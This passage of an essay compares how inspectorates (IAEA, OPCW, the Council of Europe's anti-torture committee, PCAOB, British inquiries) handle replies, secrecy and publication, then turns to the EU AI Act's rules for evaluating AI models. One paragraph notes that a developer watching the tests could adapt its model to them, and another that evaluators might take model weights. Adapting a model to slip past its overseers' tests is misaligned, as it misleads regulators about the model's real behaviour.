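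The notes give Iran more freedom than an annex would, because nobody limits their length or confines them to the findings. But each note is a separate document that appears after the report, so a government can easily read the report and miss the reply. The notes are also public, while the reports are at first restricted, so a reply to a particular paragraph reveals something about what that paragraph contains. Iran is free to disclose its own affairs, since the agency's duty of secrecy is there to protect it, but these disclosures are hard to square with its complaints about leaks.

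It is unclear whether the notes have changed any minds. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Iran rejected the finding. The notes may have persuaded some of the 14 governments that did not support it, but governments have many other reasons to withhold support.

### Three arguments for the right

The usual argument for a right of comment is that it makes reports more accurate, treats the inspected party fairly and makes that party more likely to accept the result.

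The argument from accuracy is that the inspected party knows its own site best and will notice mistakes that the inspectors missed. Eastmere would notice, for example, if a draft overstated its reactor's capacity tenfold. But the company has a reason to report only the mistakes that hurt it. Suppose a draft contains twelve errors of similar weight, six of which make Eastmere look worse than it is and six better. If the managers spot all twelve and mention only the six that hurt the company, the final report has half as many errors but is more misleading overall, because all the remaining errors make Eastmere look better than it is.

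Parties who comment on a draft have little reason to correct errors in their own favour. Accident investigators partly solve this by showing the draft to parties with opposed interests. An airline would rather the report blame a failed part, and a manufacturer would rather it blame the pilots, so each looks for errors that the other would leave alone. Adding more readers doesn't help unless they have something at stake. In ICAO's *Comments on Draft Final Reports* (2008), Australia proposed sending drafts only to states that had taken part in the investigation or were affected by the findings, because consulting others could delay the report without any benefit. In chemical and test-ban inspections, the accusing state doesn't share the inspected state's right to correct the draft, so the inspectors have to find errors in the inspected state's favour themselves.

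The argument from fairness is that a report can do serious harm without a trial, so whoever it criticises should be able to answer first. Its strength depends on the harm, so it is very strong for an executive whom a report calls dishonest and weak for a government whose declared tonnage was 2% out. It is also weaker if the company could already respond during the inspection, for example if the inspectors asked Eastmere's managers why the ledger took nine hours and wrote down the answer. Fairness requires the inspectors to raise the criticism with the managers, but it doesn't obviously require them to show the managers the draft wording. The better reason for showing it is accuracy, since an inspector can misunderstand an honest answer.

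Another question of fairness is who should have the right. If an OPCW report suggested that a foreman at Eastmere had falsified a logbook, he would depend on the British government to reply for him, and both the government and the company might prefer to let him take the blame.

The claim about acceptance has some experimental support. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Students who could give their opinion beforehand judged the procedure fairer than students who could not give one at all. So did students who gave their opinion after the decision, when it could change nothing. But a student's opinion of a procedure is very different from a ministry's compliance with a finding. The result also implies, uncomfortably, that an inspectorate could win some acceptance by listening politely and altering nothing.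 Even that may fail with a determined opponent, as Iran's long series of notes suggests.

I think acceptance by third parties is a better reason... 

than acceptance by the inspected party. Governments and the public can rely more on a finding when they have read the strongest objection to it and seen that it survives. This benefit doesn't depend on the inspected party's goodwill, but readers get it only if the reply is attached where they will see it.

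### Maxwellisation and its delays

The standard warning about the right of comment comes from Britain. In 1969 the government appointed two inspectors to examine Pergamon Press, a publishing company run by Robert Maxwell, after an American firm's takeover bid had collapsed. In 1971 they reported that he could not be relied on to run a publicly quoted company properly. Maxwell sued, arguing that they should have shown him their provisional criticisms first. A judge at an early hearing had some sympathy for this argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected his case in 1974. It held that the inspectors had to put the substance of the allegations to him while they gathered evidence, but did not have to show him their tentative conclusions.

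British inquiries nevertheless began warning people whom they planned to criticise, a practice that became known as Maxwellisation after Robert Maxwell, who had lost the case. They probably did this more out of caution than legal obligation, since sending a letter costs less than defending a lawsuit. The Inquiry Rules 2006 then made warnings compulsory for inquiries held under the Inquiries Act. Their reports may not include explicit or significant criticism of a person unless that person has received a warning letter and had a reasonable opportunity to respond.

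Maxwellisation became notorious during the Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, which examined Britain's part in the 2003 war. The inquiry began in 2009, held its last public hearings in February 2011 and reported in July 2016. Many politicians, and families of soldiers who had died, blamed Maxwellisation for the delay. It did account for most of a year, since the letters went out from late 2014 and the replies took until the summer of 2015. But the inquiry had spent much longer on drafting and on a dispute with the government over whether it could publish notes between Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

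Chilcot said in August 2015 that the responses had led the inquiry to government documents it had never received, some of which raised new issues. The government should have supplied them years earlier, but this is still good evidence that letting people comment on a draft makes a report more accurate, because without the letters the inquiry might have published its report without seeing those documents.

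Delays to another report, on the failure of the bank HBOS, led the House of Commons Treasury Committee to commission a review of the practice from Andrew Green and four other barristers. Their *Review of Maxwellisation* (2016) argued against treating it as an automatic requirement. They thought fairness had different requirements in different inquiries, depending partly on whether the person had already had a proper chance to answer the criticism. This returns to roughly what the Court of Appeal decided in 1974.

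Much of the delay comes from the number of people who receive letters, since the report must wait for the slowest reply. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of answering on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 21%. An inspection of one plant has one inspected party, so the Iraq Inquiry's experience is a poor guide to how long a comment period at Eastmere would take, though it is a better guide for a report that criticises many executives by name.

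A less visible drawback is that authors may soften a criticism they could defend, to avoid an argument. Nobody can measure this from the published text. An inspectorate could at least keep the draft, the comments and a record of each change, so that a later reviewer could check whether the evidence justified the changes.

### Replies that contain secrets

Suppose Eastmere answers doubts about its yield by describing the catalyst in its reply. The company is free to reveal its own recipe, but the inspectorate should check that the managers know which governments could read the annex. It would be more serious if the reply included the fitter's blood test results or a short method for making a nerve agent.

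The rules on replies deal poorly with confidential information in a reply. The test-ban treaty's duty to annex comments has no stated exception, so the Director-General would have to rely on the treaty's separate rules on confidential information. The PCAOB's law removes what the firm identifies as confidential, which protects the firm but not the people it writes about. A sensible rule would subject the reply to the same checks as the report. If a passage fails, the inspected party should rewrite it, because an inspectorate that edits its critic's words will seem to be hiding criticism. If the party refuses, the inspectorate can cut the passage and mark the cut. These steps take time, which is another reason to doubt a 48-hour deadline.

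### Replies that misstate the finding

An inspected party can also use its reply to misdescribe the report. The inspectors might write that they could not account for two tonnes, and Eastmere might reply that the inspectors had "confirmed that no diversion took place". Refusing to attach the reply would let the inspectorate control both sides of the argument.

Some inspectorates limit what a reply may cover. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, restricts appended comments to specific technical points on which the two sides could not agree, and excludes editorial comments. The EU's rules also say that replies to the Court of Auditors should address its observations directly. These limits keep out rhetoric but not false statements about technical points. The inspectorate's best remedy is to print the reply with a correction beside the false statement.

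Sometimes a reply misstates the finding because the inspectorate changed the draft after the reply came in. When the Government Accountability Office reproduces an agency's letter, it warns readers that page numbers in the draft may differ from those in the final report. A better practice would be to show the inspected party the final wording of any passage it disputed and give it a day or two to withdraw or adjust its reply.

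### Silence

If the rules don't say what happens when an inspected party fails to comment, that party can delay a report by not answering. Under CARC's rules, written for the older 60-day period, investigators issue the report if no comments arrive in time, unless the states concerned have agreed on an extension. The US auditing standards also let auditors publish without comments, but require them to state that the audited body provided none.

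The report should record when the inspectorate sent the draft and whether an answer came, because a missing reply can have several explanations. Eastmere might have nothing to add, its lawyers might have advised it to admit nothing, or it might have written a long reply that British officials never forwarded. The annex in an OPCW report would be empty in each case, so the report should not treat silence as agreement.

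IATA and IFALPA describe a rule that also covers cases where the investigators don't promptly release a final report or an interim statement. Another participating state can then ask the investigators for consent to issue a statement on the safety issues. If they don't reply within 30 days, that state should issue the statement after coordinating with the other participating states.

### Whether the inspectorate may answer back

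When an audited body disputes a finding, the US auditing standards require the auditors to assess its comments, change the report if the evidence supports the comments, and otherwise explain why they disagree. The Government Accountability Office often numbers the points in the margin of the agency's letter and answers each one after the letter. The PCAOB usually attaches a firm's response without comment. The two treaties don't mention an answer from the inspectors.

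An answer from the inspectorate helps readers who can't judge the dispute themselves. If Eastmere blames a fire drill for the nine hours, an official in another capital can't tell whether the drill lasted 20 minutes or all day. But an answer also gives the inspectorate the last word, which it could use to add an accusation that the inspected party had no chance to rebut. Suppose the inspectors answer that the plant's log shows a 40-minute drill. If the draft cited the log, the answer is fair, because Eastmere could have responded to it then. If the inspectors first mention the log in their answer, they have made a new finding, and Eastmere should have a few days to respond before the report leaves the inspectorate.

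## Who receives the report, and when the public may read it

After dealing with the inspected party's comments, the inspectorate sends out the report, and the people who receive it decide what happens next. Inspectorates nearly always give the report to the inspected party and a governing body, but they differ greatly in how much they share with everyone else. The IAEA and the OPCW publish almost nothing about individual sites. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee publishes most of its reports, but normally only with the state's consent. The American audit regulator withholds some of its criticisms while it waits to see whether the audit firm fixes the problems.

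### The IAEA's restricted reports

Under paragraph 90 of the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, the IAEA tells each state the results of its inspections there and the conclusions it has drawn. The Board of Governors receives a yearly Safeguards Implementation Report covering all states, and separate reports on disputed cases such as Iran. The IAEA restricts these documents to governments, including those outside the Board, and makes them available on GovAtom, the website that Iran complained about.

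The public can read the yearly Safeguards Statement, with some background and a summary from the Implementation Report. The Statement gives conclusions for groups of states and doesn't report on individual plants. The Director General also publishes his opening speech to each Board meeting. These speeches usually cover a disputed case in a few paragraphs.

The agency's restricted reports on Iran usually become public within a day. On 31 May 2025 it sent governments its latest reports, and news agencies reported the same day that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The Board did not meet until 9 June. It often releases the Iran reports officially after discussing them, but by then they have already been widely read.

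The restriction gives governments time to study a report, and the inspected state time to answer it, before public debate begins. A leak removes that time. The agency also cannot easily explain a text it has not released, so journalists and private research institutes explain it instead, and Iran's notes in reply arrive after the news stories have been published.

Leaks also give outsiders a lopsided view of safeguards. People have reason to leak a report on Iran but little reason to leak findings about a state that nobody suspects, so the detailed findings that reach the public mostly concern the hardest cases. Officials who expect a leak may also write more cautiously or omit details that the Board could have used.

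The public does benefit in one way, because it gets a full technical report instead of a few paragraphs. The Board could achieve this openly by releasing a checked version on the day it receives the report. But paragraph 5 of the model agreement requires the states concerned to consent to such a release, and Iran has been asking for more secrecy.

### Yearly totals at the OPCW

The OPCW keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, and they leak much less often than the IAEA's reports on Iran. It gives the public yearly totals. Its *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) contains no classified information and is meant for a wider audience as well as for member states without representatives in The Hague.

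Suppose Eastmere was one of the 241 industrial sites that the OPCW inspected in 2018. A neighbour who read the summary would learn that the inspectors had met their aims at every site, and that 13 of the inspections had left an issue requiring further attention. If the neighbour knew that Eastmere had been inspected, they could estimate a chance of about 5% that it was one of the 13. They could not tell from the summary whether it was, or whether the issue was a late form or a missing tonne of chemicals.

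Two years later the proportion was much higher. The OPCW (2021) reported that 11 of its 82 industrial inspections in 2020, or 13%, left such issues, and that none led to an uncertainty, the more serious grade. The pandemic had cut the number of inspections by two thirds and changed the mix of sites. Without results for each plant, a reader can't tell whether the proportion rose because the industry became more careless or because inspectors visited different kinds of plant.

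The totals are more useful for judging the inspectorate. In 2018 the OPCW inspected 42 of the 189 Schedule 2 sites open to inspection, so a plant like Eastmere could expect a visit about every four and a half years. It inspected 169 of the 4,234 plants that make unscheduled chemicals, a rate of one visit per plant every 25 years. Anyone who thinks 25 years is too long can use these published figures to argue for more frequent inspections, without needing confidential information about any plant.

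Information can also stay confidential after it becomes widely known. The 2018 summary names six of the seven countries that had declared stocks of chemical weapons and calls the seventh "A State Party", because that government wants its name treated as highly protected information. Journalists and arms control researchers have long identified it as South Korea. The OPCW still can't use the name, because the state that supplied the information controls its classification.

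### Salisbury and Navalny

The OPCW publishes more when a state wants it to. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The British government announced that the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia. Britain then asked the OPCW for technical assistance, a visit that a state requests for itself and in which the OPCW does not judge the state's compliance.

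The OPCW's team collected blood and environmental samples, and four outside laboratories analysed them. According to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018), the Secretariat sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all other member states. It also published a page-and-a-half summary. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirms Britain's identification of the chemical and adds that the chemical was very pure. Its name and structure are only in the classified report.

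A member of the public therefore had to read two documents together. The OPCW confirmed Britain's finding without naming the chemical, and the prime minister had told Parliament that it was a Novichok. This protected dangerous knowledge while still letting the public check an accusation. It depended on Britain having already made its claim publicly, and on readers trusting that ministers had told Parliament the same thing that British scientists told the inspectors.

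In a statement that the United Nations (2018) circulated, Russia complained that the public summary was too short and accused Britain of dictating what the experts could put in it. Russia could read the full report as a member state, so its complaint was about what everyone else could read. But its access gave it an advantage. Two days after the summary appeared, its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that one of the laboratories had found BZ, a different chemical that Western armies had once held as a weapon, and the public could not check this.

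The Director-General told the Executive Council that the Secretariat would not respond publicly to statements by member states, even critical ones. The OPCW nevertheless published an explanation from the head of its laboratory, who had led the team. He said the OPCW itself had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample to test the laboratories' accuracy, and that the chemical had nothing to do with Salisbury. The episode shows the main weakness of circulating a full report to governments while publishing only a summary. Any of them can quote the full text selectively, and the inspectorate can answer only by revealing more of what it meant to keep secret.

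Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight in Russia in August 2020 and was soon moved to a Berlin hospital. Germany asked the OPCW for assistance but allowed its team only to collect samples from him. The OPCW (2020) sent its report to Germany on 5 October. Germany asked it to share the summary with all member states and the public. In an earlier case, Britain had asked it to give the other governments the full report.

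The German summary still gives more chemical detail than the Salisbury one. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) describes the poison as a cholinesterase inhibitor, which blocks an enzyme that nerves need. Traces of it in Navalny's blood and urine resembled two groups of nerve agents that member states had added to the Convention's public list in 2019, but the poison itself was not on the list. The OPCW could be more specific because it could now compare the poison with publicly listed agents. It named the exact traces, called biomarkers, only in the classified report.

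Russia and Germany then disagreed about what Russia had been shown. In April 2021 Germany's delegation to the OPCW told the other members that all of them, including Russia, had access to the classified report (*Statement by the Delegation of the Federal Republic of Germany*, 2021). That October Russia was still claiming that the formula was hidden from its experts, and Germany replied that it had provided "fully sufficient information", according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021). Both may have been right, because a report on biomarkers need not contain the formula of the poison that produced them.

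Germany also controlled when its own papers became public. It sent its original request for assistance as a classified letter, and the OPCW (2021) published the letter almost a year later, in August 2021, because Germany asked it to.

In both cases the accusing state decided on publication, and the accused state had no control over the summary. A requesting state could presumably keep an unwelcome result to itself. If the laboratories had found no nerve agent in Salisbury, Britain would have had a reason not to ask for the report's release. But it had publicly announced the OPCW's visit, so its silence would have been conspicuous.

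### The anti-torture committee

The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) visits prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and other places where people are held. It has unrestricted access and the right to interview detainees in private. In return, its convention makes the report and the committee's discussions with the government confidential. The committee publishes the report, with the government's comments, when the state asks it to. It may not publish personal data without the express consent of the person concerned.

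The convention also lets the CPT sanction a state that won't cooperate or refuses to improve conditions in line with its recommendations. After hearing the state's views, the committee's members may decide by a two-thirds majority to make a public statement. The committee issued 11 of these statements between 1992 and 2024. Four were about Russia, two each about Turkey and Bulgaria, and one each about Greece, Belgium and Azerbaijan.

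Most states agree to publication without being threatened. The country figures in the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026) add up to 546 reports sent to governments by the end of 2025, of which 500 (92%) were public. Russia accounted for half of the 46 unpublished reports. Excluding Russia, almost 96% were public, and some of the rest were so recent that the governments may still have been preparing their replies.

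Economists have an explanation for why people disclose bad news they could legally hide. Suppose the committee has visited three states whose prisons deserve marks of 9, 6 and 3 out of 10, and readers know about the visits but not each state's mark. If no state publishes, readers can only assume that each deserves the average, 6. The best state therefore gains by publishing its 9. Readers then know that the two silent states average 4.5, so the middle state gains by publishing its 6. Readers can now infer that the last state is the worst, so staying silent no longer helps it.

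This works only if readers know that an unpublished report exists. The CPT announces its visits and prints a yearly table of unpublished reports for each country. The public doesn't know which chemical plants the OPCW has visited, so silence from a plant like Eastmere would not arouse suspicion. The state also has to care what readers think. Russia allowed the publication of only four of the 27 reports on it, despite four public statements by the CPT. The unpublished ones include reports on ten visits to Chechnya and the North Caucasus, according to a Council of Europe announcement described in Soha's *Nga rút khỏi Công ước chống tra tấn*. Russia has since withdrawn from the convention, with effect from 1 November 2026.

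Bulgaria responded better to the sanction, at least by becoming more open. The CPT criticised it publicly in March 2015, and that December the government agreed to let all future reports be published. All 16 reports on Bulgaria are now public. But the committee issued a second public statement about the country in 2021, so publishing the findings had evidently not been enough to make the government act on them.

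On 3 July 2024, the CPT published its *Public statement concerning Azerbaijan* (2024) together with the full report on a 2022 visit. Hajizada (2024), in *Commentary by Aykhan Hajizada, Spokesperson of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, called this unprecedented and objected that the convention required his country's consent. His objection has merit, because the convention treats a report and a public statement separately and makes only the statement a sanction. The committee could reply that it may make a statement "on the matter" and that the report is the evidence for it. If the committee is right, an uncooperative state risks the release of the whole report, which is a much heavier sanction than a statement alone.

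More and more states consent in advance to publication, under what the CPT calls the automatic publication procedure. San Marino became the 18th to do so in 2025, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed in early 2026. The dates of six reports that the CPT published in 2025 suggest that the procedure isn't mainly a way to publish faster.

| Country visited | Automatic publication | End of visit | Report published | Months between |
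|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (Greenland) | Yes | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 |
| Austria | Yes | March 2025 | November 2025 | 7 |
| Cyprus | No | April 2025 | December 2025 | 8 |
| Bulgaria | Yes | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 |
| Czechia | Yes | April 2024 | March 2025 | 11 |
| France (Guadeloupe and French Guiana) | No | December 2023 | March 2025 | 15 |

Six reports are too few for a proper comparison, and Cyprus has also published all ten of its reports while deciding on each one separately. The advantage of consent in advance is that the government gives it before it knows what the inspectors will find. A minister who decides after reading about prisoners sleeping on the floor may delay publication until after an election. If the government has already consented, blocking publication would mean withdrawing a public promise, which is more embarrassing than staying silent.

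### The PCAOB's twelve months

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 uses the threat of publication to get audit firms to fix their faults. The PCAOB's reports on these firms have two parts. The first, which it publishes straight away, describes failures in particular audits without naming the companies audited. The second includes any criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its auditors. These criticisms stay secret if the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. If it doesn't, the Board may publish them.

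The 12-month rule gives a firm a strong reason to repair a fault after an inspection. Suppose publishing a criticism would cost the firm $10 million in lost business, and fixing the fault would cost $6 million. If the Board published at once, the firm would lose the $10 million whether or not it fixed the fault, and might see little point in spending another $6 million. Under the rule, it can avoid the $10 million loss by spending $6 million on the repair.

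A year's grace gives a firm less reason to prevent the fault. A firm that expects immediate publication risks losing $10 million if inspectors catch the fault, while one that expects a year's grace risks only the $6 million repair, which it would have had to spend anyway to avoid the fault. It may as well wait and see whether the inspectors notice. The rule also fails if the repair costs more than the lost business. A company that chooses an auditor during those 12 months won't know about the criticisms.

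The wait can be much longer than 12 months, because the Board has to decide whether the firm has adequately fixed the problems, and the firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review an unfavourable decision. Deloitte was the first of the four largest firms to have such criticisms published, in October 2011. They came from a May 2008 report on a 2007 inspection, so they described the firm as it had been four years earlier.

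### What inspection and disclosure did to audits

The evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits is fairly good. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that admitted the American inspectors and some in countries that did not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

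Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from others in ways that affect audits, although this is less worrying because the two groups were similar beforehand. A greater limitation is that the countries that admitted inspectors also had part of the findings published, so the study can't separate the effect of the visits from the effect of the published reports.

Some of the improvement came from bad auditors leaving the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients each left between 2001 and 2008. They had worse records than the auditors that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) also raised the cost of auditing in ways unrelated to inspections, so the improvement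 can't all be credited to inspections.

Whether clients respond to published findings seems to depend on which findings they can read. Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another, and the published reviews gave an overall verdict and described weaknesses in quality control. The PCAOB's public reports gave neither. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied whether firms gained or lost clients after each kind of report. Clients responded to the old reviews but not to the PCAOB's early reports, even though the PCAOB was an independent regulator. Clients may have relied on the parts that were left out, and they may also have needed more time to learn how to read the new reports.

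Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, studied smaller audit firms whose quality-control problems the Board had made public because the firms had not fixed them within a year. These firms then lost significant market share, which supports the idea that clients value the normally secret part of the report. But a firm that can't fix a known problem in that time is probably badly run in other ways, and it might have lost clients without any publicity.

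Losing clients doesn't necessarily make a firm do better audits. In December 2007 the PCAOB fined Deloitte $1 million over its audit of a drug company. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, compared Deloitte with the other three large firms over the next three years. Deloitte found it harder to keep and attract clients, and its fees grew more slowly, but its audit quality did not differ measurably from theirs before or after the order. The study covers one penalty against one firm for misconduct in a particular audit, so it is only indirect evidence about inspection reports.

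None of these studies tests the 12-month rule. The rule applies to every firm the PCAOB inspects, so there is no comparison group of firms that the Board criticizes publicly right away. The research supports inspection and suggests that clients punish firms for published criticism, but it can't show whether a year's delay leads to more repairs than immediate publication would.

### Deterrence and candour

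Publication is meant to inform people with a stake in the findings, such as a prisoner's family or an investor, and to deter violations. It deters violations only if readers understand the findings and can respond in a way that hurts the inspected party, such as by taking their business elsewhere, and if the party would rather comply than suffer that response.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that publicity deters violations. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began to issue press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually about $40,000. Employers just above the cutoff had behaved about as badly as those just below it, but only those above it got a press release. Johnson compared other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of each group, and found 73% fewer violations near employers that had been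 the subject of a press release. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

These employers had workers and customers nearby who might read the local paper. A ministry that runs a prison has no customers, and a chemical plant that sells to a few manufacturers may not care about local press coverage. Johnson's result is therefore strong evidence that publicity can deter violations, but not that it always will.

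In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. In a famous paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalyzed the data and found no clear effect after accounting for a salmonella outbreak in southern California that had raised admissions before the grades appeared.

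The objection to publication is that it makes inspected parties less candid. The managers at Eastmere might tell an inspector in confidence that their ledger is unreliable because they dismissed the bookkeeper. If they expected to read this in a newspaper, they would answer only what the inspector had asked. This objection fails if the inspectors can learn the same thing another way, as does the broader argument that inspectors must accept secrecy in exchange for access.

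Until 1993, members of the US central bank's interest-rate committee (FOMC) believed that nobody kept a full record of their discussions. That year they learned that transcripts existed, and the bank agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, which created a natural experiment on candour. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) analysed the language of the transcripts and also found more conformity, especially among newer members. However, it found that newer members came to meetings better prepared, and it judged the overall effect to be positive.

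So people become more guarded when they expect publication, even if it will come five years later. But the experiment studied officials debating policy with colleagues, whereas a company under inspection answers to an inspector who can demand documents. The experiment doesn't show that inspectors would lose information they couldn't get in other ways, and I know of no study that measures this directly.

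The loss of candour should matter least where inspectors have strong powers, as PCAOB and CPT inspectors do. In its 2026 report, the CPT describes most governments' replies as constructive but complains that some are "particularly defensive" about ill-treatment by the police and answer its findings by reciting the law. Comparing replies from states that publish automatically with those from other states might show whether publicity causes this defensiveness, though governments that accept automatic publication are probably more cooperative to begin with.

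Candour matters more when inspectors need someone to explain what the documents leave out, such as why a manager cancelled a test. Often only an individual then needs protection, which the inspectorate can provide without keeping the whole report secret. The CPT interviews prisoners in private and can publish what it learns without identifying them. Inspectors at Eastmere could also promise not to identify a foreman, but this would do little to protect him if he were the only person who could have known what he told them.

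## What AI laws say about audit secrecy and publication

Legislators have answered some of these questions for AI developers much more fully than others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the power to inspect developers and detailed rules on business secrets, but the EU's procedural rules don't require it to publish its findings. California mostly has developers report on themselves and lets them redact what they publish. The US federal government reviews some models before release under a framework it has kept from the public.

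### The Commission as an inspectorate

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind well-known chatbots, and places extra safety duties on developers of the most capable ones. According to Kodama and Chen's guide for developers' staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), these duties apply to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless it gets a waiver. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the inspectorate.

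The European Commission's lightest power under the EU AI Act is to request documents. *Article 91* lets it ask for the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. If the experts find serious grounds for concern, *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk. The same article lets it ask a developer to restrict a model's sale or withdraw it.

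Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which outside software sends questions to a model, and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lists further kinds of access. Evaluators may get the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. They may also inspect and alter the system's state while using it, and the Commission may demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

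The regulation does not provide for managed access, so an AI developer, unlike Eastmere, has no right to propose a substitute. The developer can only argue that a request goes beyond what is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission sets the technical means and the deadline in its decision, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

The Commission may require a developer to switch off the logs that would record the testing. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed this power in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* because a developer that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. That danger is real, but logs are the closest thing a developer has to the escorts who accompany inspectors around a chemical plant. If a model's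 weights later turned up for sale, a developer without logs would struggle to show whether an evaluator had taken them. The regulation limits the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, which leaves room for a third party to keep a sealed log.

The outside experts must commit to secrecy under Article 78, the Act's confidentiality article. They are also subject to Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, which binds officials to professional secrecy even after they leave. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has adequate security protocols, and it may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. A developer may object to an expert who lacks independence. To judge independence, the Commission considers the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, so the review may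 not cover someone who left the industry two years ago.

### Answering the Commission

The Commission's regulation gives developers no right to see a draft evaluation or comment on it. If the experts test an outdated version of a model by mistake and conclude that it gives usable help with making a nerve agent, the mistake may surface only when the Commission decides to act on the result. An air accident investigator would have to show a draft to the parties, who could point out such an error.

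If the Commission intends to fine a developer, it sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence, and can ask for more time. The reply may run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or nearly 40,000 words. Supporting evidence doesn't count towards the limit, so the 21-day deadline will usually be more limiting than the page limit. The Commission need not consider anything that arrives late, which implies that it must consider what arrives on time. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to attach the reply to its decision.

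Different rules apply when the Commission seeks safeguards rather than a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces the provision, which applies the procedural rights in the EU's law on product inspections. Under that law, a company normally has at least ten working days to be heard before the authorities act, except in urgent cases. The AI Office may also choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on prima facie evidence, before it opens proceedings for a fine.

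A developer can answer an accusation properly only if it can read the evidence, but some of that evidence may be another company's secret. The regulation therefore gives the developer every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer may read the rest of the file without redactions, except for the Commission's internal papers. They may not share what they read, even with the developer. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the Commission must be told, and that person must give assurances that they no longer have the documents.

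Outside advisers can therefore check a rival's complaint without revealing the rival's methods to the developer. But the developer's own engineers, who understand its model best, can't read the file. An outside expert might see that a competitor's test looks odd without knowing the detail of the model that would explain why. The advisers have one week to ask for a version they can show their client, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

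### Who decides what is secret in the EU

The regulation's rule on redaction is stricter than most that inspectorates apply. When a company claims that part of a document is secret, the Commission may require it to justify the claim for each document or passage. The Commission may also demand a version with the secrets removed and a short description of each deletion. If the company fails to provide these, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

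The Commission can also overrule a company's claim of secrecy, either because the information isn't secret or because an overriding interest justifies disclosure. It first warns the company and waits a week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information at least a week after notifying the company. Like the IMF, the Commission decides what is secret before anything is disclosed, whereas the Digital Services Act lets online platforms make their own redactions first.

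These tests matter because a company has an incentive to claim too much secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade secrecy claims among the difficulties of enforcing the Act. However, the procedure applies to documents that the Commission obtains for proceedings that could end in a fine. It decides what the accused company and other participants may read, and has little effect on what the general public may read.

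The March 2026 draft had no provision for publishing the outcome of an evaluation. One of Uuk's seven recommendations was to publish a summary of the findings, redacted to protect genuine trade secrets. He also asked that experts declare their interests and that the Commission dismiss those whose independence was compromised. The final regulation includes versions of both safeguards, but it still contains no duty to publish findings. It does let the Commission ask companies to mark the secrets in its decisions, so people other than the addressee are evidently expected to read some of them.

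The public might therefore never learn of an evaluation that leads to no decision. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee can put pressure on governments that suppress its reports because its visits are public knowledge. If the Commission doesn't announce its evaluations, the public won't know which developers have passed, which have been warned and which it has never tested.

### Outside evaluators under the EU's code

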